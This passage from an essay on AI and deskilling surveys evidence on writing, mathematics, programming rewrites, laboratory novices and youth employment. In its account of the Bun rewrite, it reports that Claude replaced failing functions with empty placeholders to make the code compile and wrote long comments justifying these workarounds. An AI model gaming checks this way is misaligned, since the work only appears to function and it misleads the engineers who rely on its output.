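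Tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author. At the study's rates, a trained writer would have charged $25,000 for that many words. But the $81 covers only raw text. Somebody would still have to plan the book, join the pieces together and edit them. Chakrabarty and colleagues left out the cost of that work, so the saving on a finished book is smaller than the difference between these two figures.

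### Choosing, editing and taste

The trained writers disliked machine-like prose, while general readers hardly minded it. Software that looks for AI writing flagged 97 per cent of the ordinary models' passages. The more machine-like it rated a passage, the less the trained writers liked it, partly because such passages contained more clichés. The trained writers also agreed with each other much more often than general readers did, which suggests that they were applying a shared standard.

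A shared standard helps skilled writers earn a living only if buyers hold it too, or an editor who holds it decides what gets published. Tuning the model weakened even this protection. The software flagged only 3 per cent of the tuned model's passages, and the trained writers no longer marked down those the software rated as more machine-like.

How much editing still matters is less clear. Noy and Zhang found that it added nothing, but their participants mostly replaced a placeholder or moved a sentence in a generic document. A novelist who has to keep a plot consistent over 300 pages has much more to fix. The best-supported view seems to be that editing matters more in longer and more specific work, though a better model will leave less of it to do.

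The evidence is strongest for choosing, because in Kenya it separated the owners who gained from those who lost. Otis and colleagues see something similar in book publishing, where established authors have used AI to produce more, while newcomers with the same tools have released many dull books. Choosing also depends on knowing the field, since a newcomer may find a suggested plot original when a well-read writer can recognise it as stale.

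Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 working writers for *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*. Those who treated AI as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction, while those who saw it as a rival did more to keep up their own skills. Writers who strongly saw it as both reported high productivity and kept practising, but were less satisfied than those who saw it only as a collaborator. The survey collected writers' own accounts at a single moment, so it cannot show whether their attitudes changed their work or the reverse.

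### Does this open creative work to more people?

The hopeful argument is that creative work has always excluded people who lack skills that take time and money to acquire. With a language model, someone who has a good story but writes clumsy prose, or who has to write in a second language, can produce something others enjoy reading. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* lists lower technical barriers among AI's possible benefits. The experiments give this some support. Doshi and Hauser's less creative writers caught up with the others, and the customer-support assistant improved agents' English, especially outside the United States. People who write for pleasure also gain, even if they sell nothing.

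The opposing argument is that work anyone can do soon pays little, as Babbage expected. Its supporters add that the newcomers' skill is borrowed. A tuned model can imitate a novelist because it has trained on the novelist's books. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that American copyright law should not allow such training without permission when the model's output competes with those books. The framework knitters made no such complaint about the wide frame, which did not copy any particular knitter's work.

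*Human vs. LLM Creativity* describes critics' concern that AI raises the standard of acceptable work but may make the best work worse, because its text converges on the most probable ideas. Doshi and Hauser's results support only part of this. Stories written with GPT-4's ideas were more alike, but the most creative writers' stories were rated as highly with those ideas as without them. Each reader saw only six stories, so none would have noticed the loss of variety across the whole collection.

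Both arguments could be right, because the hopeful one is mainly about who can make things and the opposing one is mainly about what they can earn. The evidence for wider access is fairly good for short pieces, but the evidence that newcomers will be able to make a living is much weaker. People who bought cut-up stockings could not have made them at home, so the untrained worker at the wide frame still had something to sell, whereas a firm that needs a press release can ask the model for one directly. To get paid, an untrained writer has to offer something beyond the model's output, such as local knowledge, a good idea or better judgement. The earnings of freelancers and translators are a better guide than these experiments to how often buyers will pay for it.

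## How much skill do research and programming still need when a model does most of the work?

The wide frame let a hosier replace a skilled knitter with a less skilled one, but it still needed an operator. The Luddite complaint about cheap labour assumes that a less skilled worker runs the machine. In parts of mathematics and programming, a language model now does nearly all the work, and the few people still involved are usually experts.

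### Proofs that came from a model

In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted the solution to a problem that had been open for decades. Their method finds a minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins every point in a network, such as the least cable that would connect a group of towns. It runs in linear time, so a network twice as large takes only about twice as long. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that earlier methods either fell just short of linear time or relied on random choices.

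Khanna and his co-authors wrote that the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it. The theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent about two years on the same problem.

A month earlier, a model had made progress on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The method taught in algorithms classes takes a number of steps proportional to *n*² for a list of *n* numbers, and nobody had found a substantially faster one. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a billion numbers, that change alone would save less than 2 per cent of the steps, and the method has so much fixed overhead that it may never be practical. Theorists cared because they had argued that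 many other problems were hard by assuming that no such improvement existed.

Anthropic's model Claude found an algorithm for multiplying two large tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer are wanted. Coppersmith's older method breaks the multiplication into smaller and smaller pieces and computes every entry. Claude's version skips the pieces that don't contribute to any wanted entry. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar shortcuts, starting from different formulas, but failed.

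Alman and Vassilevska Williams received the algorithm after Claude had found it, so they first had to understand it. They then simplified and strengthened it and worked out its consequences. Theorists had spent years proving that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another, mostly as evidence that both were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could instead use those proofs to speed up a long list of problems at once. They also left out some slightly faster versions that they had generated with Claude because those were much more complicated, a choice that a newcomer would have had little basis for making.

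Other researchers have used models more as partners. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) includes two theorems whose underlying ideas its authors developed in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra. They checked for themselves that the results were correct and original. When Claude improved a bound concerning the Riemann zeta function from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, two mathematicians at Anthropic validated its paper and wrote a concise version for specialists. Two outside experts also examined it.

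Experts did the remaining work in all these cases, but that doesn't prove the work required expertise. Experts are also the people most likely to be studying such problems and to hear about a result early. Checking is also becoming easier to automate. Claude verified the main results on 3SUM with Lean, a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language. Aaronson, discussing AI proofs of another conjecture, says that a Lean proof gives more certainty than journals normally require. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the authors intended, but that is much less work than checking the whole proof.

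A correct proof can be nearly unreadable. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of them. Moshkovitz had worked towards proving the conjecture for years, yet she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask the model Astra to piece together a clear statement of one step from claims scattered through the text, a request that a reader with less training would hardly have known to make.

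### Two programs rewritten by agents

The evidence of what people still do is clearer in programming, because engineers have described two large projects in detail. In both, agents translated an existing program into another programming language, Rust.

The first program, Bun, runs and builds software written in JavaScript. Its developers had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and their mistakes caused leaks and crashes. Rust catches many such mistakes before the program runs. The second program runs GitHub's coding agent, Copilot.

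| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of old code | More than 800,000 lines of new code |
| Time taken | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Engineer in charge | Jarred Sumner, who wrote the original | Stephen Toub, a Distinguished Engineer at Microsoft |
| Cost of using the models | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate without agents | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |

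At these prices, three engineers would have been cheaper for Bun only if each had cost less than about $55,000 for the year, not counting Sumner's own pay. American software companies usually pay experienced engineers much more than that. The engineers who ran the projects made the estimates of the time saved, and they had reasons to be enthusiastic, since Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot.

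In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express the old code's patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide, and Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, and two others checked the translation for faults. At the busiest times, about 64 copies were working at once.

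For most of the 11 days, Sumner read Claude's output and looked for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, several copies of Claude used commands that disrupted each other's work, so he banned those commands. Later he asked for code that would compile, or turn into a working program. Claude began replacing functions that caused errors with empty placeholders and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

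A beginner could have typed the same instruction. It was harder to notice that code was wrong even though it compiled, and Sumner knew the program well enough to do so. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

Sumner could also run the new code against an existing collection of more than a million checks, which represented years of earlier work on what the program should do. Even so, Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Many of them came from lines that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

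In Braverman's terms, Sumner kept the conception and gave the execution to Claude. His written guide resembles the instructions that Taylor's managers prepared for machinists. Taylor still needed a worker to follow those instructions, but Sumner did not have to hire a cheaper programmer because Claude did all the work that programmer would have done.

GitHub's project needed more people than the "just one engineer and a team of agents" the company credited. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other software. But no human read all 800,000 lines. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team replaced the old program piece by piece, in 128 sets of changes, using automated tests as well as human review.

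Neither company would have spent a year of a team's work on its rewrite without a model, so that year should not be counted as jobs lost. Sumner says his team would never have done the rewrite by hand, because it would have meant a year without fixing bugs or adding features. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) also says that a rewrite of this size could not have been afforded before agents. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub as saying that the rest of the team kept expanding the program during the rewrite. The jobs at risk are those of engineers whose employers would otherwise have paid them for similar work.

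Rewrites also suit agents unusually well. Engineer's Codex (2026) explains in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that the old program serves as a specification, so the new one can be tested against it. With a new product, somebody has to decide what it should do and how it should feel to use, often by trial and error. A rewrite can still go wrong where the old program does something useful that nobody wrote down. When Downie moved his own blogging software to a new system, before agents existed, he had to keep old web addresses working and let users log in with their existing passwords. An engineer who has worked with a program for a long time is more likely to remember such requirements.

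### Novices in a biology laboratory

In an experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could help novices acquire laboratory skills that might be misused. Models were already outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but those tests don't show whether a novice can get the right advice out of a model or act on it during weeks of practical work.

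Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with help from models available in mid-2025 or with only the internet. Everyone attempted the same tasks in a real laboratory, and independent judges decided who had succeeded. Of the people with models, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

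So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit from the models. On the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, but this gap could be due to chance. The models do not appear to have turned novices into competent laboratory workers, but they may have helped with some of the steps.

Much of laboratory skill is manual or visual, such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keeping bacteria out of samples, and recognising cells that look unhealthy. A model can describe these tasks in text, but a novice still has to practise them. When something goes wrong, a novice who doesn't know that the colour of a liquid matters won't mention it, and a model that relies on the novice's description can't take it into account.

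Stronger models might do better. A model that watched the bench through a camera could notice a mistake the novice had not thought to report. It might also find a procedure with fewer delicate steps, or control laboratory robots that handle the liquids. Better advice alone may help less, because steady hands take practice even with good instructions. The trial used models more than a year old, so it doesn't show how much today's models would help.

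Good evidence is scarcer for trained laboratory scientists. A widely discussed 2024 paper reported large effects from AI in a materials laboratory, but its findings can't be relied on. MIT, where its author had been a student, said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper's withdrawal.

### Scientists who use AI

A much larger study looked at careers instead of tasks. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers, using a language model to identify those whose authors had used AI in their research.

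Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. They also became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But research using AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22 per cent less. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data, where the tools work best. Doshi and Hauser similarly found that GPT-4's ideas improved writers' individual stories but made the stories more alike.

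The career figures probably overstate what AI did for these scientists. Ambitious researchers and well-equipped laboratories may have adopted it first, and they would have published more anyway. Most of the papers also predate capable language models, so they used earlier kinds of AI, such as software that classifies images. Most importantly, the people in the study were already scientists, so their success with AI is little evidence of whether someone without scientific training could now do the same work.

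### Can anyone do research now?

The best argument that anyone can do research or programming with a model is that the person sometimes contributes very little. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos to find mathematical flaws in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and in a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result had a practical effect on existing computer systems. Willison reproduces some of the prompts, which are short, blunt and full of spelling mistakes. The researchers mostly urged the model to keep trying, because it tended to treat the problem as impossible.

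Encouragement of this kind takes no mathematical training. But the person writing the prompts also proposed a specific weakened version of AES as the next target, and rejected results that did not improve on existing attacks or were not worth publishing. This required knowing roughly what other researchers had already achieved, which is much less than a cryptographer normally needs to know to find an attack, but more than most people know.

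Even when a project needs little skill, its cost can keep people out. An AI project on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, began on 1 September 2026 and finished within a week. It produced 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that models write in), which Willison calculates would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Few amateurs could pay that much. But the cost varies enormously between problems, and prices for a given level of model ability may fall.

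An amateur with an ordinary subscription can probably obtain correct proofs of many small results, and Lean can help confirm them. The amateur will find it harder to tell whether a result is new or whether anyone would want it, though a model can help by searching earlier papers and explaining them. An untrained person can therefore do research, but all the important results described above involved trained people, at least in choosing the problem or in checking and explaining the answer.

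### Experts as supervisors

For now, the experts are better described as supervisors. Sumner and Toub decided what they wanted, watched for plausible mistakes and judged when the work was finished. Alman and Vassilevska Williams decided which version of an algorithm other people could use. This work takes skill, and Moshkovitz can imagine a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas, which AI could help them check and carry out.

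The work also takes fewer people. If one engineer can run a project that used to need a team, employers will need fewer engineers unless they start many more projects. Something similar happened to the accounting clerks described earlier, whose pay rose while their number fell. A programmer who loses a job this way is replaced by a model and a colleague who may well be better qualified, rather than by somebody with less training.

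The need for expert supervision could be temporary, because models already do parts of the supervising. Other copies of Claude reviewed nearly all the code in Bun before Sumner saw it, and Lean can replace much of the checking that mathematicians used to do by hand. As models make fewer mistakes, experts will spend less time catching them. Skill in choosing problems may stay useful for longer, because the choice depends partly on what people want, but models can suggest problems too. If models also learned to choose well and explain clearly, experts would have no obvious advantage left in producing research.

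One reason to keep a person in charge, even if the model is more capable, is that a person can take responsibility for the work. Alman and Vassilevska Williams state that they take full responsibility for their paper, and a company whose software fails will want to know which engineer approved it. But people can properly answer for work only if they understand it, which is harder when nobody has read all the code. An employer could keep a supervisor mainly as someone to blame, which would protect the job but not the skill.

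The evidence from late 2026 therefore best fits the view that experts still need to supervise the work models do, and fits less well with the views that anyone can do research or that experts are already unnecessary. It gives much less reason to expect this need to last.

### Mathematicians and weavers

*Mathematicians and Luddites* (Singh, 2026) compares mathematical proofs to cloth. Making cloth by hand took so much time and skill that people who could do it had a secure place in society. Once machines made cloth cheap, most of those jobs disappeared, and the valuable skill became designing clothes. Singh expects a few leading mathematicians to hold a similar position for a while, since hardly anyone else can read what the models produce, but he expects AI to overtake them later too.

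Singh admits that he is stretching the analogy. Its main weakness is that the people who gained from cheap cloth were mostly not those who had lost their work making cloth, and a Lancashire weaver of 1820 had little chance of becoming a fashion designer.

Mathematicians who can interpret a machine's proofs may now be in a similar position to hand weavers in the 1790s, when cheap machine-made yarn increased demand for weaving. The weavers lost their advantage as newcomers entered the trade, but mathematicians are less likely to lose theirs this way, because learning to follow a research-level proof takes years.

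The power loom took decades to replace the weavers. Mathematicians may have much less time, since the models that write the proofs can already help to explain them. But most mathematicians have a protection the weavers lacked, because universities pay them a salary, partly for teaching, rather than a rate for each proof.

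## Have employers replaced skilled workers with cheaper ones who use language models?

If language models affected workers as the wide frame did, employers would now be hiring more people with little training, and trained workers' pay would be falling. Payroll and hiring records since 2022 show neither on a large scale. In offices, the people doing worse are mostly the young and inexperienced, whereas under the Luddite pattern employers would be hiring more of them. Freelance writing and translation fit the pattern better, at least on pay.

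### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed a fixed set of its client firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks were to language models, with much office work ranking high and construction ranking low.

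Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations therefore had 89 at the end, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 in the rest. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent. Total employment at these firms also rose, by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

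The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones.

Pay has hardly changed. Among people who stayed at the same firm, basic pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at every age. Starting pay for young recruits was not obviously connected with exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the two opposite effects in Autor and Thompson's model, from losing expert tasks and from losing simple ones, may cancel out. Employers may also be slow to change pay. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so some pay cuts could have gone unnoticed.

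How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data that classifies conversations with Claude by whether users hand over a task or work on it with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in an occupation grew about 10 percentage points more slowly for each standard deviation increase in how much of the work users hand over. The link weakened steadily with age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no similar decline where people mainly use Claude as a helper.

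The economists suggest that language models replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice. Recent graduates have plenty of textbook knowledge but little practical experience. The idea is plausible, but occupations that depend on textbook knowledge also employ more graduates, and the economists could not separate the effects of these two factors.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

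American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Critics argue that the slowdown in hiring began too early for AI to have caused it, because job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked that spring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explain the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the gap, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their measure of sensitivity uses rate changes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make or build things, so it may miss the effect of higher borrowing costs on office work. More persuasive evidence is that the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked and was nearly as large without technology firms.

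Over-hiring is another possible cause. Exposed occupations did well during the pandemic, and employers may have hired too many people and cut back since. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed. That gain was gone by November 2022. A simple correction should have ended there, but relative employment fell about another 17 points.

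Education is harder to adjust for. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce that is more than 35 per cent graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates, the gap halved to about 9 points. If young graduates are struggling for some unrelated reason, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But if AI hurts graduates because it can do what their degrees taught them, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

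The size of the gap also depends on the data. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference in growth between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points at ADP's clients but only 2 points, and possibly zero, in a large government survey. ADP's clients in the study include few very small firms. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the results, traces most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The paper does not claim to have measured the effect of AI. The 19 per cent figure is best treated as a warning based on one large group of employers.

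### Firms that brought in AI

Comparing firms avoids some of these problems. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025) used résumés and job advertisements covering nearly 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms between 2015 and 2025. They counted a firm as having adopted AI if it advertised for an "AI integrator", someone to put the technology to use in the business. They compared junior and senior employment at these firms with that at other firms, before and after adoption spread.

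From the first quarter of 2023, junior hiring slowed sharply at the adopting firms, while senior employment kept growing. Lichtinger and Hosseini also compared juniors with seniors, so a slump that hit everyone at a firm equally could not explain the slowdown in junior hiring. According to AI World, the effect was strongest for workers with a middling educational background and weaker for those above or below that level.

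The main objection is that firms chose whether to adopt. A company that had already decided to rely on a smaller, more senior staff might advertise for an AI integrator as part of the same plan. The measure is also rough, since a firm whose employees all use ChatGPT counts as a non-adopter if it never advertised such a post. Early 2023 was only weeks after ChatGPT's release, which left little time to reorganise work, though some employers may have held back from hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

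### France and Canada

The French evidence is similar to the American. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues looked at permanent contracts, the most secure kind of French employment. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, they used administrative records of hiring and departures from January 2019 to March 2026, and had a language model rate how well AI could do each occupation's tasks. The ratings accounted for the expertise, physical presence and human contact the work needs. Translators, interpreters and journalists were among those rated most exposed to AI.

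The table shows changes for workers aged 21 to 29 since November 2022.

| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| New permanent contracts | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| Permanent contracts that ended | −23% | −6% |

*Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (Journal du Net, 2026) reports on a study of more than 1,500 occupations, which found about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in the exposed occupations. The difference in hiring, 20.8 points, shrinks with age.

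The second row of the table matters as much as the first because when fewer people leave, a firm has fewer posts to fill, so hiring can fall steeply even if the number of employees doesn't. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Nervous workers might have stayed in their jobs and left fewer openings for newcomers even without AI, but that would not explain why this happened so much more in the exposed occupations.

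Statistics Canada concluded in November 2026 that young people were finding it harder to get a job but that AI was not necessarily the reason, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a generally weak labour market, though this weakness could hide a modest effect of AI in a few occupations. Statistics Canada's earlier paper, *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), found that programming employment had grown among people aged 30 to 49 but stagnated among those under 30. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* reports little sign of a large effect overall, but some signs that certain people find it harder to get work in the most exposed occupations.

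Programming is probably the clearest case in any of these countries. The French statistics office, INSEE (2026), notes that employment in the industry has fallen for about two years in both France and the United States, while the value of its output has risen. Firms are getting more from fewer programmers, as GitHub did with its rewrite, and newcomers are likely to be affected most.

### The reverse of colting

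In their address of 1812, the Nottingham knitters complained that hosiers hired colts, workers who had not served an apprenticeship, in place of men who had. Employers today are instead keeping their experienced staff and holding back from hiring beginners, so a young programmer could complain that they hire only experienced workers.

The economics also differ. A hosier gained from employing a colt because the colt's wages were lower and the frame still needed someone to work it. A language model costs much less than a beginner's salary and can do many of the tasks that firms used to give beginners. Senior employees still have to decide what the firm wants and check the model's output, but they have less need for juniors. This is closer to the earlier example in which a machine does the routine work and the expert stays, although the people who did the routine work now often have degrees.

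The comparison with colts is less exact here, because recent graduates have formal training but lack experience, while many colts had experience but had not served a full apprenticeship. The modern equivalent of a colt would be someone without a degree who does graduate work with the help of a model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not identify such people because they used the usual education level in each occupation rather than each worker's own. They found that in occupations with few graduates, young workers' employment grew where exposure was low and fell where it was high. Exposed occupations that had always been open to people without degrees were therefore not taking on more young workers either.

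This is evidence that employers have not so far done what the first Luddite claim describes, but it does not show that they couldn't. In the Argentine experiment, less educated people with an AI assistant wrote better replies than more educated people without one. Employers could therefore hire less educated people and give them assistants, but they mostly have not. They may distrust applicants without degrees, or have found that a model supervised by one experienced worker costs even less. Beginners have lost this year's wages and also the chance to learn a trade in a junior post.

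### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

All of these studies measure changes in hiring or employment and examine whether AI could explain them. When a company announces layoffs, it gives its own explanation. In June 2026, the French Treasury's economics department, DG Trésor, observed that the first redundancies attributed to AI were mainly in finance and IT, but that research could not yet determine the total effect on employment.

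A company's own explanation for job cuts is weak evidence of their cause. Investors may react better to cuts blamed on new technology than to cuts blamed on poor sales or earlier over-hiring, and a company that sells AI has a further reason to credit it. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. Counts of announced layoffs also miss the main change in the payroll records, because a firm that stops recruiting graduates has no layoffs to announce.

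Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and others that found suggestive signs of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed graduates in California. The Banque de France surveyed some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Genre and Parpais report that two thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, mostly in support functions. The firms expected it to moderately reduce employment over the next three years, but this is a forecast, as was the Stockport mill owner's figure of £50 a week.

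### Freelancers get fewer jobs and lower pay

Freelancers resemble the framework knitters more than salaried programmers do, because they work at home, are paid by the piece, and can lose a customer suddenly. Economists can also see changes in freelance work quickly, because online platforms such as Upwork, where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them, record each job and its price.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) compared job posts on one large platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent relative to posts for work that relied on manual skills. After image generators appeared, posts for making images fell by 17 per cent. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed freelancers and found that those in occupations exposed to AI lost about 2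 per cent of their monthly contracts and 5 per cent of their monthly earnings.

Experienced, top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest, and may have done worse. A good reputation protected them less than seniority protects an employee. The Luddites would have expected this, since a machine that makes ordinary work acceptable reduces what buyers will pay for excellent work. It is less clear from the two studies who got the lost work. Some of it may have gone to cheaper freelancers with ChatGPT, but many clients probably stopped hiring anyone and used ChatGPT themselves. Both studies cover only the first months of a technology that has since improved greatly, so today's effects could be much larger.

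*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) draws on interviews with freelancers who say that clients now produce routine work with AI, notice that it sounds like a machine or contains mistakes, and hire a freelancer to fix it, paying less than they used to pay for original work. It is a position paper and gives no figures for how common this is or how far rates have fallen.

Translation went through the same change earlier. As machine translation improved, agencies began paying translators a reduced rate to correct machine drafts, a service called post-editing. A fluent mistranslation is easy to miss, and Rajpal argues that repairing one may take more care than translating from scratch. Similarly, finding a plausible-looking bug in generated code may take a more senior programmer than writing the original function would have.

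If so, these workers' pay has fallen even though their work takes as much skill as before. Clients pay less because they believe the machine has done the difficult part. Rajpal cites experiments in which people paid less for AI-assisted work of the same quality because they thought it had taken less effort. Something similar happened to the knitters when a hosier graded fine stockings as coarse and paid the coarse rate. The second Luddite claim can be true for freelancers even where the first is not, because their pay depends on how much skill the buyer thinks a job needs.

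### Translators before and after language models

In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) measured the effect of machine translation on translators' jobs across 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023, using searches for Google Translate as a proxy for its use. The number of translators grew by about 0.7 percentage points less for each additional percentage point increase in use. In total, there were about 28,000 fewer translator jobs than there would otherwise have been.

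Those 28,000 are mostly jobs that were never created, so the profession could still have grown. The study compares places, and those where more people use Google Translate may differ in other ways, such as how many immigrants live there. Most of the 13 years it covers came before ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of what a cheaper and weaker tool did than of what language models are doing now. However, translators' high ranking in the French study suggests that the pressure on their jobs has not eased.

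These figures don't show that less skilled people took over the translating. Someone who needs to understand a foreign email can paste it into Google Translate without hiring anyone. Agencies that still need a reliable translation send the draft to a person who knows both languages, as they did before. The price and the amount of work have changed most.

### Freelancers in Nairobi

Kenyan freelancers are the cheaper workers in many of these comparisons, and clients in richer countries hire them partly for that reason. If language models mainly helped cheaper workers do skilled work, these freelancers should be among those who benefit.

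*AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) studied four kinds of online work: writing, transcription, virtual assistance, and web and software development. It broke each into tasks and estimated how far AI could automate a task, replace the worker or help the worker do it. It used these estimates to calculate one score for how much the work would change and another for how much the change would threaten the worker's livelihood.

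The first score was high for all four kinds of work. The second was lower and varied among them, partly because freelancers spend a lot of time on unpaid tasks. If AI shortens those tasks, it makes up for some of the loss on paid ones.

Latif then surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20 of them. They described growing competition and changes in how they worked. Those who had learned to use AI well had different worries about losing work from those who had not. The sample is small, and people who had already given up freelancing were unlikely to be in it.

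Competition among freelancers may be the closest parallel to colting in this evidence. Latif cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which freelancers who specialised in writing began to bid for programming jobs, saying that ChatGPT had made coding easier to get into. An established programmer on the same platform could make the knitters' complaint about people who had not served an apprenticeship. But bidding for a job does not mean winning it, and some of the newcomers were people whose own trade had shrunk, like the displaced workers Marx described.

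### What remains of a job after Claude's tasks are removed

One estimate points towards deskilling in general. For its *Economic Index* report of January 2026, Anthropic matched a sample of Claude conversations from November 2025 to an official American list of the tasks in each occupation, and estimated how many years of education each task needs. It then removed the tasks that people already use Claude for and compared the education needed for each job's remaining tasks with that needed for the full set.

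Suppose a job consists of four equally important tasks that need 18, 16, 13 and 13 years of education, an average of 15. If Claude takes over the first two, the average falls to 13 and the job becomes less skilled. If it takes over the last two instead, the average rises to 17.

The tasks Claude covers need 14.4 years of education on average, compared with 13.2 for all tasks across the economy. Removing them would therefore lower the average education needed in most of the affected jobs. A travel agent, for example, would lose planning complicated trips and keep selling tickets and taking payments. In some jobs the average would rise. A property manager would lose the bookkeeping and keep the negotiating.

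Autor and Thompson reasoned the same way about the inventory clerks, but Anthropic's estimate is for jobs that have not yet changed. It counts a task as gone once enough people use Claude for it, although many of them still write part of the answer themselves or check it. It leaves out new tasks that a job might gain, such as supervising agents. Years of education are an imperfect measure of skill, since bargaining with a difficult tenant may take long experience but no degree. Claude's users are not typical workers, so the list of covered tasks partly reflects who likes to use Claude.

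The estimate also cannot show what employers will do. If travel agencies found that planning no longer needed a trained person, they could hire less educated agents at lower pay, which would fit the Luddite pattern. They could also keep their current staff and give each agent more customers, or close branches because customers plan their own trips with Claude. In the first case, the share of less educated agents should rise and pay should fall. American payroll records so far show little change in basic pay and fewer young recruits in exposed occupations, which fits the other two outcomes better.

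## Do people who use language models lose skills, or fail to learn them?

A young person who gets a first office job may learn less from it than earlier beginners did, because a model now does much of the work they used to learn the trade from. This would be never-skilling, the failure to learn a skill in the first place. Experienced colleagues may lose skills they already have if they stop practising them.

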